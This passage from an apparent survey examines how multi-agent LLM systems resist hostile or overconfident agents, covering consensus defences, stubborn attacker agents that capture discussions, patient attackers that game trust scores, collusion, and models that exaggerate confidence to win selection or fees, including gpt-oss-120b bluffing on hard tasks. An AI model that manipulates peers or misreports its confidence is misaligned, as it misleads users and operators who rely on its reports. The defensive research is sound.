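Dropping neighbours can cut an agent off from the other agents, so Lee and colleagues require SAC's network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. If r is F + 1, that member still hears from someone outside after dropping F neighbours, so the network cannot split into groups that are closed to each other.

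A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, the highest possible for that size, so F can be at most 3. SAC's guarantee therefore does not cover six faulty agents out of seven. The condition also assumes that no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, and honest agents that make mistakes count as unreliable. Lee and colleagues set F to 3 in their tests, which matched the number of weaker and hostile agents in most of their groups, but a designer who did not know that number would have to guess it.

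When the condition holds, a reliable agent is guaranteed to keep only answers that it scored at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from any reliable agent. Those answers can still be wrong. For example, if the agent mistakenly scores a reliable neighbour's correct answer 0.1, it may keep a wrong answer that it scored 0.2.

### When the receiver is overconfident

SAC depends on agents that can recognize a right answer, and Lee and colleagues name the overconfident receiver as a key way it could fail. Suppose the receiver is a weak agent that has a wrong answer and scores it 0.95. It also gives 0.95 to another weak agent that made the same mistake, 0.5 to each of the four stronger agents, which are right, and 0.1 to the hostile agent. With F set to 3, the receiver drops the hostile agent and two of the right ones. It is then told to prefer higher scores and revises its answer after reading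 two right answers marked 0.5 and a wrong one marked 0.95.

The MATH results suggest that something like this happens. The weaker agents, running GPT-3.5-turbo, had four neighbours that were each right about 80% of the time, but their own accuracy rose only from 26% to 34%. Under CP-WBFT they reached 49% by copying, despite the hostile agent.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are biased towards their own answers. SAC's prompt may reduce this bias because it presents an agent's own answer in the same way as everyone else's. But this cannot help an agent that solves the problem again and repeats its mistake.

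The scoring could be better. The agent is told to work through the problem step by step but also to respond with a single number, so a model that does not reason before replying has to judge the answer without working through the problem. The program takes the first number in the reply as the score, so a reply that began with "Step 1" would be scored 1.0.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of hostile behaviour, in which an agent gives a stored answer to a different kind of question. Such an answer is probably easier to reject than a plausible mistake about the question being asked.

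### Confidence from token probabilities

An operator could instead measure confidence from token probabilities, so that an agent writing "1.0" has no effect. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) found that dropping or discounting messages with low token-probability confidence made groups more robust, but less effectively as the rounds went on.

The operator needs direct access to these probabilities, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes that many proprietary APIs do not provide them. If each agent's owner supplies the numbers instead, the owner can falsify them as easily as stated confidence. CP-WBFT's hidden-layer probe requires even more access. As Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persuasion from Within*, the operator would have to read every agent's activations, including those of hostile agents.

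Even an accurate confidence reading shows only how likely the model was to write those words. An agent whose prompt dictates a wrong answer may write it with little uncertainty. The agent's role can also affect its token probabilities. *The Confident Liar* (2026) found that, through the middle of their replies, agents that built an argument had token probabilities about 0.05 higher than agents that criticized it. If CP-WBFT measured confidence over the whole reply, a gap of this size would be enough to make a critic adopt the answer it was criticizing.

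Ju and colleagues found that receiver-side scoring and a version of CP-WBFT based on token probabilities each gave debating agents only partial protection against the paper's strongest attack. Neither defense helped when the agents had to agree on a number.

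## Stubborn and assertive agents in open discussion

An agent can take over a group without reporting a false confidence of 1.0. In an ordinary discussion, where no program weights the answers, it can gain similar influence by repeating its view and never changing it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes this with the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to model discussions among people.

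### The Friedkin-Johnsen equation

The equation treats an opinion as a number. On a two-way question, 0 could mean that an agent is certain of one answer and 1 that it is certain of the other. In each round, every agent updates its opinion as follows:

new opinion = γ × first view + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions]

Stubbornness, γ, is the weight an agent gives to the view it held before the discussion. Inertia, α, is the weight it gives its current opinion when comparing it with its neighbours' opinions. The weighted average uses edge weights, each of which is the share of an agent's attention to its neighbours that goes to one neighbour, so an agent's edge weights add up to 1.

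Suppose the honest agents all start at 0, the right answer, while an attacker stays at 1 whatever the others say. Each honest agent gives the attacker an edge weight of 0.3 and the other honest agents a total of 0.7. If the honest agents have no stubbornness or inertia, they move to 0.3 after one round and to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 after two, so they then lean slightly towards the wrong answer.

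| Stubbornness γ | Inertia α | After rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.15, 0.28, 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.13 |

Inertia alone or a smaller edge weight only delays the capture. With an edge weight of 0.05 and no stubbornness or inertia, the honest agents would pass 0.5 in round 14 instead of round 2. But if they keep half their weight on their first view, with the original edge weight, the pull back towards 0 eventually balances the pull towards 1, and they settle at about 0.23.

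The equation does not account for which agent is right. If the agent fixed at 1 has the correct answer, the agents without stubbornness all learn it, while those with a stubbornness of 0.5 still stop at 0.23. Stubbornness slows learning from a better-informed peer and limits how much the other agents can ever learn.

Some firmness seems to help. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. A program combined each agent's current verdict with its neighbours' verdicts, scaled by stated confidence. The researchers varied the weight on the agent's own verdict, or self-weight, from 0 to 1. This self-weight resembles inertia more than stubbornness. A value of 0.75 usually worked best. In a fully connected group running GPT-4o, accuracy was 74% at a self-weight of 0, 85% at 0.75 and 80%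 at 1. Even at 0.75, an agent with six equally confident neighbours gives its own verdict only a third of the total weight. Han and colleagues say only that the standard errors were below nine points, so the pattern across set-ups is better evidence than any single gap.

### How well the equation fits language models

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions with six models, from the fairly small Ministral-3-14B to Gemini 3 Flash. The agents answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suited a request. One agent in each group was an attacker, prompted to treat a random wrong answer as its own belief, keep defending it, and rebut the others. The agents read messages, replied, and wrote down a probability for each answer option, all without using the equation. The researchers fitted it to those probabilities afterwards.

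The fitted equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' probabilities, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to data through round 7, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. This test is weaker than it seems because opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so predicting no change after round 7 might have done nearly as well.

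*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support from networks of 48 small agents discussing medical statements. A simple rule based on each agent's current belief and the mix of beliefs in the whole group closely reproduced how far the group came to agree. In groups of different models, knowing which model an agent ran also improved predictions of its final belief. Equations of this kind therefore probably predict the behavior of groups better than that of individual agents.

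The attacker's position mattered a lot. In a star network, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which communicate only with the hub. Many systems with a coordinating agent have this shape. The table gives the attack's success rate in groups of six, measured as how often honest agents moved from a right answer to a wrong one on questions the group got right without an attacker. The middle column, added for comparison, gives the average final opinion the equation predicts for honest agents with a stubbornness of 0.5, no inertia and equal edge weights.

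| Attacker's position | Predicted average opinion | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.50 | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 0.17 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.08 | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, but the order is the same in both. Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made the attack less successful, though this helped less when the attacker was the hub. Prompts that made the honest agents more persuasive also helped most models, but Ministral-3-14B remained easy to mislead. Because the attacker both insisted on its answer and argued for it, we can't tell from these success rates which had more effect.

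### Trust scores as a defence

Abedini and colleagues' proposed defence tries to lower the attacker's edge weight. An operator who has some questions with known answers gives each agent a trust score and writes it beside that agent's messages. The prompt tells the receivers to follow the answer with the most trust behind it, even if another answer has more supporters. The operator can set the scores in two ways, or combine them:

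- In a warm-up, every agent answers ten graded questions. Its score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% gives 0.64, and the score then stays fixed.
- With spot checks, every agent starts at 0.5, and the operator adjusts the scores after a random 20% of the questions.

The last two columns show the results against a patient attacker, which answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts misleading the group afterwards.

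| Success rate of the attack | No trust scores | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Both, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Trust scores work well against an attacker that is wrong from the start, except when spot checks are used with MiniMax-M2.5. A fixed score is worse than none against the patient attacker, because the operator has told everyone to trust it. Spot checks undo much of this harm, but for three of the five models the attack still succeeds more often than it does without trust scores. Abedini and colleagues assume a worst case in which the attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up. However, the operator grades only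 the answer an agent gives before the discussion, so an attacker could answer correctly at first, argue for a wrong answer in later rounds, and keep its score.

Agents can also come to trust a peer without any scores. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested models from 2024 with six scripted peers. GPT-4o lost 24% of its right answers when the peers were wrong, and 38% when they were wrong after being right in earlier rounds. The effect varied by model, and Gemma2-27B lost fewer right answers when the peers had been right earlier (28% instead of 40%).

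### A forceful falsehood before a judge

A single argument can be enough to mislead a model. In Agarwal and Khanna (2025), *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, one copy of a model received the right answer to a question about a common misconception, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can), and explained it neutrally. A second copy received a false answer and argued for it emotively, without expressing any doubt. A third read both arguments in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The five open models tested were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), so the results may not carry over to today's leading models.

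The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna's main measure, CW-POR, weights each choice by the judge's confidence, so it is the share of the judge's total confidence placed on falsehoods. They calculate confidence by multiplying the judge's rating, rescaled to at most 1, by its token-probability confidence. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a token-probability confidence of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.74.

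Suppose a judge chooses the falsehood on four questions out of ten. If it is equally confident every time, CW-POR is 40%, the same as the unweighted rate. If its confidence is 0.5 when wrong and 0.9 when right, CW-POR falls to 27%. If its confidence is 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right, CW-POR rises to 50%. Comparing the two rates shows whether the judge is less confident when it is misled, which matters if a group weights its verdict by confidence. But CW-POR cannot detect general overconfidence, since doubling all the judge's confidences would leave it unchanged.

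Agarwal and Khanna found that most judges did best when speeches were limited to 90 to 120 words, perhaps because shorter ones explained too little and longer ones left more room for rhetoric. Judges were usually less confident when misled, but Phi-4, one of the largest models in the test, still stated fairly high confidence.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a forceful style, because the forceful speech always supported the false answer. Some judges may also have believed the misconception before they read anything.

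### Wording, repetition, numbers and argument

Later studies separate these influences by asking a model a question without its peers' messages, then asking again with messages that vary in one feature. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests 23 open models this way. The table shows how many right answers a model replaced with its peers' wrong one.

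| What the scripted peers did | Broad knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave it, but one gave the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave it | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four gave it and said they were certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four gave it with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

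Models yielded more on subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and yielding across the 57 subjects in the broad-knowledge test. Model size made no clear difference. Some of the correct answers that models gave up were probably lucky guesses. But even when a model had kept its correct answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers changed it 15% of the time on broad knowledge and 34% of the time on hard science.

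Surprisingly, Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who said they were certain had less influence than peers who simply stated the answer. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, compared plain statements with hedged ones instead, and found that the plain ones had more influence. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost always answered correctly on its own, a note saying "The answer is B" raised the error rate by 16 percentage points more than a note saying that the answer was probably B but the writer was not sure. With a false argument attached, the difference was 27 points. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly found that "not very sure" was the least persuasive of 21 ways for a user to introduce a claim to 14 models. Together, these results suggest that an agent gains influence by leaving out its doubts, but not by adding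 emphasis.

Ni also measures the effect of argument separately. When the note came before the question, adding a false argument raised the error rate from about 14% to 67%. Adding unrelated sentences of about the same length slightly reduced errors, so the extra length was not the cause. The one-line reasons in Hussain and Nielbo's test added only about two points on broad knowledge. Ni's arguments were much stronger, since another model had written them to be as persuasive as possible.

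Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of speakers. Their six models, all small, gave up 10.3% of their right answers when asked to double-check. When the prompt stated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone, they gave up 66.5%. Attributing the six statements to six numbered people lowered this to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. In a smaller test on two of the models, one unattributed statement overturned 91.6% of right answers and six copies overturned 74.7%, so repeating the statement within a prompt did not make it more persuasive. Six named speakers, however, overturned more right answers (62.7%) than one did (51.3%). Repetition over several rounds, as in Abedini and colleagues' discussions, may have a different effect.

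### Who the peers appear to be

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another. Even meaningless labels had an effect, as a model told that it belonged to Group Blue followed Group Green only 4.2% of the time. Calling the peers "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%. Such a prompt doesn't verify the label, so an attacker that could choose its own description would easily gain influence. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

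Evidence on whether authority sways models is mixed. In Ni's test, attributing a note to a professor or the session's organizer, instead of another participant, raised Qwen3.5-27B's error rate by about 10 points, or 25 when the note included a false argument. In Seo and colleagues' test, a user's claimed expertise changed accuracy by at most two points. Models also differ widely. In a test Ni cites, a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's right answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

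### The cost of resisting

Wrong peers sway a model more than right peers do. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models by showing them six peers' answers without arguments. The share of right answers that the models abandoned was 47 percentage points higher when the peers were unanimously wrong than when they were divided. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected was only 19 points higher when the peers were unanimously right than when they were divided. Part of the gap may arise because the questions a model gets wrong are harder.

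Making models firmer also makes them reject more correct advice, as the Friedkin-Johnsen equation predicts. Hussain and Nielbo tested the strongest published remedy, a reflection prompt, on broad knowledge. It raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected when peers were right by 15.3 points. Five such prompts, including one they had designed to avoid this, had much the same effect. Reasoning before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. In Ni's experiment, showing the model its own earlier reasoning protected its right answers, but a correct note without an argument then fixed only 23% of its wrong answers, down from 80%. A correct note with an argument still fixed 71%.

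A model's confidence gives little indication that other agents have persuaded it of a wrong answer. In Hu and Qu's experiments, models that had switched to a wrong answer gave it an average token probability of 0.92. A confidence-weighted vote after the discussion would give those answers some of the largest weights.

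## Agents that inflate confidence to gain influence

An agent may exaggerate its confidence to get more work, more attention or more say in the answer. Some systems already use confidence to assign work. In *Agora* (2026), agents bid for parts of a task, and a bid rises with the agent's calibrated confidence and falls with its cost and delay. *MarketBench* (2026) turns a model's stated chance of success, p, into the price at which it would take on a programming job, (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p. If the cost and the penalty for failure are both 1, a stated chance of 0.9 gives a price of 1.22, and 0.5 gives a price of 3. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was sharply overconfident on these jobs and GPT-5.2 was underconfident, so a buyer looking for the lowest price would favour Gemini more than its results justified. Nothing suggests that Gemini overstated its chances in order to win jobs, but an agent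 that wanted the jobs would overstate its chances in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues treat reporting confidence as a strategic choice with a payoff. In their main test, six agents each retrieve documents for a web search and report how likely those documents are to be relevant. The two agents with the highest reports are selected, and a program merges their documents into a list of five. The agents submit their documents before they report, so they can manipulate only the reported number.

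### Why a proper score is not enough

An obvious defence is to pay each agent by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty when nothing else is at stake. Zhou and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score, multiplied by a weight w. An agent that believes its chance is q but reports q + d then loses w × d² on average. If the higher report also wins it a place worth b, exaggerating pays whenever

b > w × d².

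With a weight of 1 and a benefit of 0.05, an agent gains by exaggerating its confidence whenever its true confidence is less than √0.05, or about 0.22, below the cutoff. A larger weight narrows this range but never eliminates it, because the agent gets the full benefit as soon as it crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero. Deterring an agent that is only 0.01 below the cutoff would require a weight of 500.

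A smoother reward does less harm. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that if the benefit rises in proportion to the reported confidence, the Brier score leads every agent to exaggerate by the same amount. If the benefit rises steadily from 0 to 0.05 as the report goes from 0 to 1, and the weight is 1, that amount is 0.025. The reports stay in the right order, and anyone who knows the constant can subtract it, except near the top of the scale, where reports are capped at 1. An agent that values its weight in a raw-confidence vote faces roughly this kind of reward. ReConcile's table has cutoffs again, since an agent's weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 when its report reaches 0.9. Any vote also has a cutoff if the agent cares about winning and not about the weight itself.

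### What the agents did

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models respond to these incentives. They kept each agent's documents and first confidence fixed and asked the same model for a final confidence under three sets of rules. The agents, two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave 1,200 reports under each set of rules.

| Rules | Average change in confidence | Share of agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
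|---|---|---|
| Nothing at stake | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same reward plus the Brier payment | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column must count reports that exceeded the original cutoff, because four agents cannot all move into two places. Individual reports were noisy, differing from the first confidence by 0.185 on average even with nothing at stake. But the changes in the table are relative to those neutral reports, so noise does not explain the rise.

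The Brier payment seems to have restrained the agents more than the payoffs justified. In this test, a place was worth 1 and the weight was 1, so by the inequality above, an exaggeration of any size was worthwhile if it won a place. Yet nearly half of the agents below the cutoff stayed below it. When agents could see their rivals' reports and look up the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Agents that calculate better may therefore need stronger safeguards.

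### Two ways to cancel the benefit

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) offers a simpler remedy. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case the mayor will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so gains from predicting rain. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score, adjusted to offset whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The forecast then affects the forecaster's total payoff only through the score.

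Zhou and colleagues apply this to agents as compensated proper scoring. A selected agent's payment is

w × score − b,

and an agent that isn't selected gets only w × score. Since selection itself is worth b, the two cancel.

Their own mechanism, audited pivot scoring, adds two terms for a selected agent:

w × score + v × outcome − charge − b.

Here v is the value of the place, and the outcome is 1 if the agent's documents are relevant and 0 if not. The charge is the value the other agents lose when this agent is selected, measured by their own reports. If there is one place with v = 1 and the best rival reported 0.69, the selected agent is charged 0.69. It therefore expects to gain from selection only if it believes its documents have more than a 0.69 chance of being relevant, much as a bidder in a second-price auction gains only if the item is worth more to it than the next-highest bid.

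The table shows this case for an agent that believes its chance is 0.6, with b = 0.05 and w = 1. The figures include the benefit of being selected.

| Payment | Reports 0.6, not selected | Reports 0.7, selected | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.76 | 0.75 + 0.60 − 0.69 = 0.66 | −0.10 |

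Agents score best by reporting their true confidence under both repairs, pivot scoring and compensated scoring, but the margin is ten times wider under pivot scoring. When an agent's true confidence is near a cutoff, the loss from exaggerating shrinks in proportion to the gap between them under pivot scoring, and in proportion to the square of that gap under compensated scoring.

Both need someone to find out which answers were right. Checking everything is expensive, so the platform audits a random sample, 30% by default, and divides each audited payment by 0.3 to keep the average the same. The sample includes agents that were not selected. It must not depend on the reports, because agents may then leave things out to get a higher payoff. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models that saw the expected payoff of each possible report overwhelmingly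 chose to leave things out when the audits depended on what they reported, and overwhelmingly chose the truth when the audits did not.

### How well the repairs worked

Zhou and colleagues tested both repairs on 200 searches. They gave the agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report but didn't mark the best one. The model made the final choice.

| | Average distance from private belief | Crossed the cutoff | Right agents in the right order |
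|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

"Right" here means the agents that would have won if everyone had reported their private belief. Compensated scoring did seven points better on this measure, and the lead is probably real (the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 12.5 points). Pivot scoring had fewer cutoff crossings, but the difference is small and reported without a margin of error. When accurate payoffs are available, the simpler method is at least as good.

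Pivot scoring is less sensitive than compensated scoring to errors in the payoffs. In a simulation, a program chose the report with the highest payoff for each agent after adding random errors of about 0.05 to the payoffs. The errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under pivot scoring. Compensated scoring did as well as pivot scoring only when its weight was about 8, which multiplies by 64 the variance that auditing adds to the score payments.

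The calculator makes the results in the table look better than they might be in practice. If an agent's private belief is on the list of permitted reports, the calculator shows the highest payoff next to the honest report, so the test mostly shows that the models can pick the highest number from a list. Zhou and colleagues did not test either repair on agents without the calculator. In the audit study, models chose the truth much less often when they were told only how the audits worked and were not shown the payoffs.

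### Where the payments break down

The platform needs an accurate estimate of what selection is worth to an agent. If it underestimates a benefit of 1 by 5%, the agent keeps an uncompensated benefit of 0.05, and under compensated scoring it again gains by inflating its confidence to close any gap below 0.22. Under pivot scoring, with a second place worth 0.63 as in the experiments, the limit is about 0.07. In the simulation, a 5% error cut the share of searches with the right agents in the right order from 100% to about 15% under compensated scoring and 46.5% under pivot scoring. A benefit the platform cannot observe at all, such as a fee an agent's owner earns for each selection, would cause the same problem on a larger scale. Boutilier shows that limiting the uncertainty about an expert's interests also limits how far the expert will misreport, but truthfulness is no longer guaranteed.

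Agents can also collude. In the worked example, suppose the rival believes its chance is 0.69 but reports 0.3, and no third agent reports more than that. The first agent then wins the place by honestly reporting 0.6, and its charge is only 0.30. It gains 0.30 and the rival loses about 0.24, so a developer who owned both agents would gain about 0.06 overall. The truthfulness proof by Zhou and colleagues covers one agent at a time, so it does not rule out collusion.

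Sparse audits make the payments erratic. With a 10% audit rate, an audited payment is ten times its normal size, and more than half of the rounds have no audit. Payment variance was 15 times its full-audit level in the search task and 30 times in a second task, where six agents diagnosed database faults. The average incentive is unchanged, but that is enough only for an agent that is indifferent to risk.

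Lovén and Tarkoma describe a fix that needs no compensation, for an agent that faces a fixed bar instead of rivals. The operator raises the bar by √(b / w), where b is the benefit of acceptance and w is the weight. If it wants agents with a true chance of at least 0.6, and b is 0.05 and w is 1, it sets the bar at 0.82. For an agent at 0.6, the penalty for reporting 0.82 equals the benefit of acceptance. Agents below 0.6 therefore report honestly and are rejected, while those between 0.6 and 0.82 all report 0.82 and are accepted. The operator accepts the same agents as it would if everyone were honest, but it cannot rank those that report 0.82. In a contest for two places, the bar is also not fixed, because the cutoff depends on the rivals' reports. The method also fails if the benefit is too large. With a target of 0.6 and a weight of 1, no bar works when acceptance is worth more than 0.16,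 and a place in the search test was worth 1.

### Honest reports of poor beliefs

These payments can only get an agent to report what it believes. In the search test, the agents' private beliefs had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.138, and the two Qwen models scored 0.575 and 0.528. DeepSeek also had the most to gain from lying. When a program chose the reports that earned the most under the Brier payment alone, DeepSeek's reports differed from its beliefs by 0.668, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models, probably because its honest confidence was often low and left more room to exaggerate.

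Zhou and colleagues therefore tried to improve the beliefs first, with a method from *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2024). The agents deliberate in two stages and adjust their confidence based on whether the others agree or disagree. The average Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198. But the quality of the search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale from 0 to 1 where scores are higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list.

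Both can happen because the Brier score depends on the level of every agent's confidence, while selection depends only on how the six agents rank on one search. In a made-up example, only one of the six has relevant documents. It reports 0.9 and the others report 0.7, so it ranks first, but the average Brier score is a poor 0.41. After deliberation, it reports 0.3, two others report 0.4 and three report 0.2. The Brier score improves to 0.155 because most of the documents are irrelevant and the lower reports reflect that. However, the one useful agent drops to third and is no longer selected.

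If a calibration method changes the order of agents on a question, honest reporting cannot restore it. When a program chose the reports, the reports under pivot scoring matched the revised beliefs exactly, but search quality stayed at 0.364. Under the Brier payment alone, exaggerated reports lowered it further, to 0.301. An operator choosing between agents should therefore check whether a calibration method preserves their order on individual questions.

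### One agent and a user who remembers

Reputation might keep an agent honest even without audits or payments. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this in *The Confidence Game* with one agent and one human user over two rounds. In each round, the user can do a task themselves, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee to try it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. It succeeds 85% of the time on easy tasks and 15% of the time on hard ones. It knows which kind each task is and reports either high or low confidence. The user wants to delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%, and can find out whether the agent succeeds at a task only by delegating it.

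The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it gets easy tasks. Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the user expected every high report to be honest, it would put a failure down to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail too. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, and lose no trust if it failed. The second round is the last, so a strategic agent has no reason to protect its reputation and always reports high if its report has any effect.

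In the first round, the effect of reputation depends on how much trust the agent has to lose:

- If the user's trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.
- If one failure would end that trust, a bluff earns a fee now and has an 85% chance of costing the agent the next one. It bluffs every time if the current round makes up more than about 46% of its total payoff. If it is more patient than that, it bluffs only some of the time.
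- If trust is so low that even a success after a high report would not preserve it, the agent bluffs every time only if the current round counts for more than half.

These results apply to a user who delegates after high reports and not after low ones. A patient agent with a fragile reputation does not become fully honest, because the user would then see its failures as bad luck again and it could bluff safely. It often bluffs more as the user's trust grows, so a good reputation can give an agent more freedom to exaggerate.

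Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. When trust would have survived a failure, always bluffing was the best strategy, but the model bluffed on only 55% to 75% of hard tasks, depending on how much the current round counted. It estimated the chance that the user would delegate at 68% on average when delegation was certain, and it treated secure trust as if a failure could destroy it. The model seems to have held back because it misjudged the user, so a model that judged the user better might bluff more.

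The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its signal need not match the truth and that it should maximize its payoff. The result therefore shows what the model does when given a motive and permission to send a false signal. The rate varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt.

In another test, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. The table compares its answers when asked plainly with its answers inside the game.

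| | Plain question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers at 0.9 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 0.096 to 0.192, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. Confidence also differed less between right and wrong answers, which is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the reports because recalibration cannot restore lost discrimination. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0.

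The same loss of information also leaves users worse off. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the version of the game where the model knew its true chances, a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what they would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss. The calculation assumes that the agent always reports high confidence in the second round, which the experiment did not test.

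### From a user to a group of peers

The argument against relying on reputation applies to peers too, since other agents, like users, can't tell a bluff from bad luck. With a record of outcomes they could eventually detect exaggeration, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the size of the exaggeration. An agent that exaggerates by 0.05 can go undetected for about four times as long as one that exaggerates by 0.1. Agents in a debate usually don't learn any outcomes. If the operator grades only the answers the group adopts, an agent that expects to be wrong can also protect its record by reporting low confidence so that the group doesn't adopt its answer. Auditing unselected agents, as in pivot scoring, prevents this.

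Honesty is harder for agents competing with each other than for an agent facing the user's fixed 60% threshold. Among six agents, the cutoff rises as others exaggerate, so an honest agent that deserved a place may have to exaggerate to keep it. In the search test, a program chose the highest-reward reports for the agents. Quality fell from 0.453 to 0.274 when agents were rewarded only for being selected, and to 0.328 when a Brier reward was added.

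An agent in a group may also have no interest in being selected. The models in these experiments exaggerated after a prompt explicitly offered a reward for being chosen, and neither team tested an ordinary debate without one. An operator can avoid creating this motive by not mentioning selection in the agents' prompts and not rewarding it in training. That doesn't help when the agents have different owners, who may each profit if their own agent is chosen.

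## Recalibrating agents by their past accuracy

If an operator has graded an agent's earlier answers, then when the agent reports a confidence of 0.95, the operator can look up how often its earlier answers at 0.95 were right and use that rate instead. This works whether the agent misjudges its own ability or exaggerates to gain influence, but only if it keeps behaving as it did before.

### Replacing a number with its record

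The simplest method is histogram binning, which groups an agent's past answers by reported confidence and replaces each reported confidence with its group's accuracy. Suppose an agent has reported 0.95 forty times and was right 24 times. Its next 0.95 becomes 24 / 40 = 0.60, and its log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 0.41. Two peers disagree with it on a yes-or-no question. Each reports 0.65 and has been right 65% of the time at that confidence, so each has a weight of 0.62 and together they win by 1.24 to 0.41. They would have lost by 2.94 to 1.24 without the correction, and by 0.8 to 0.6 under ReConcile's fixed table.

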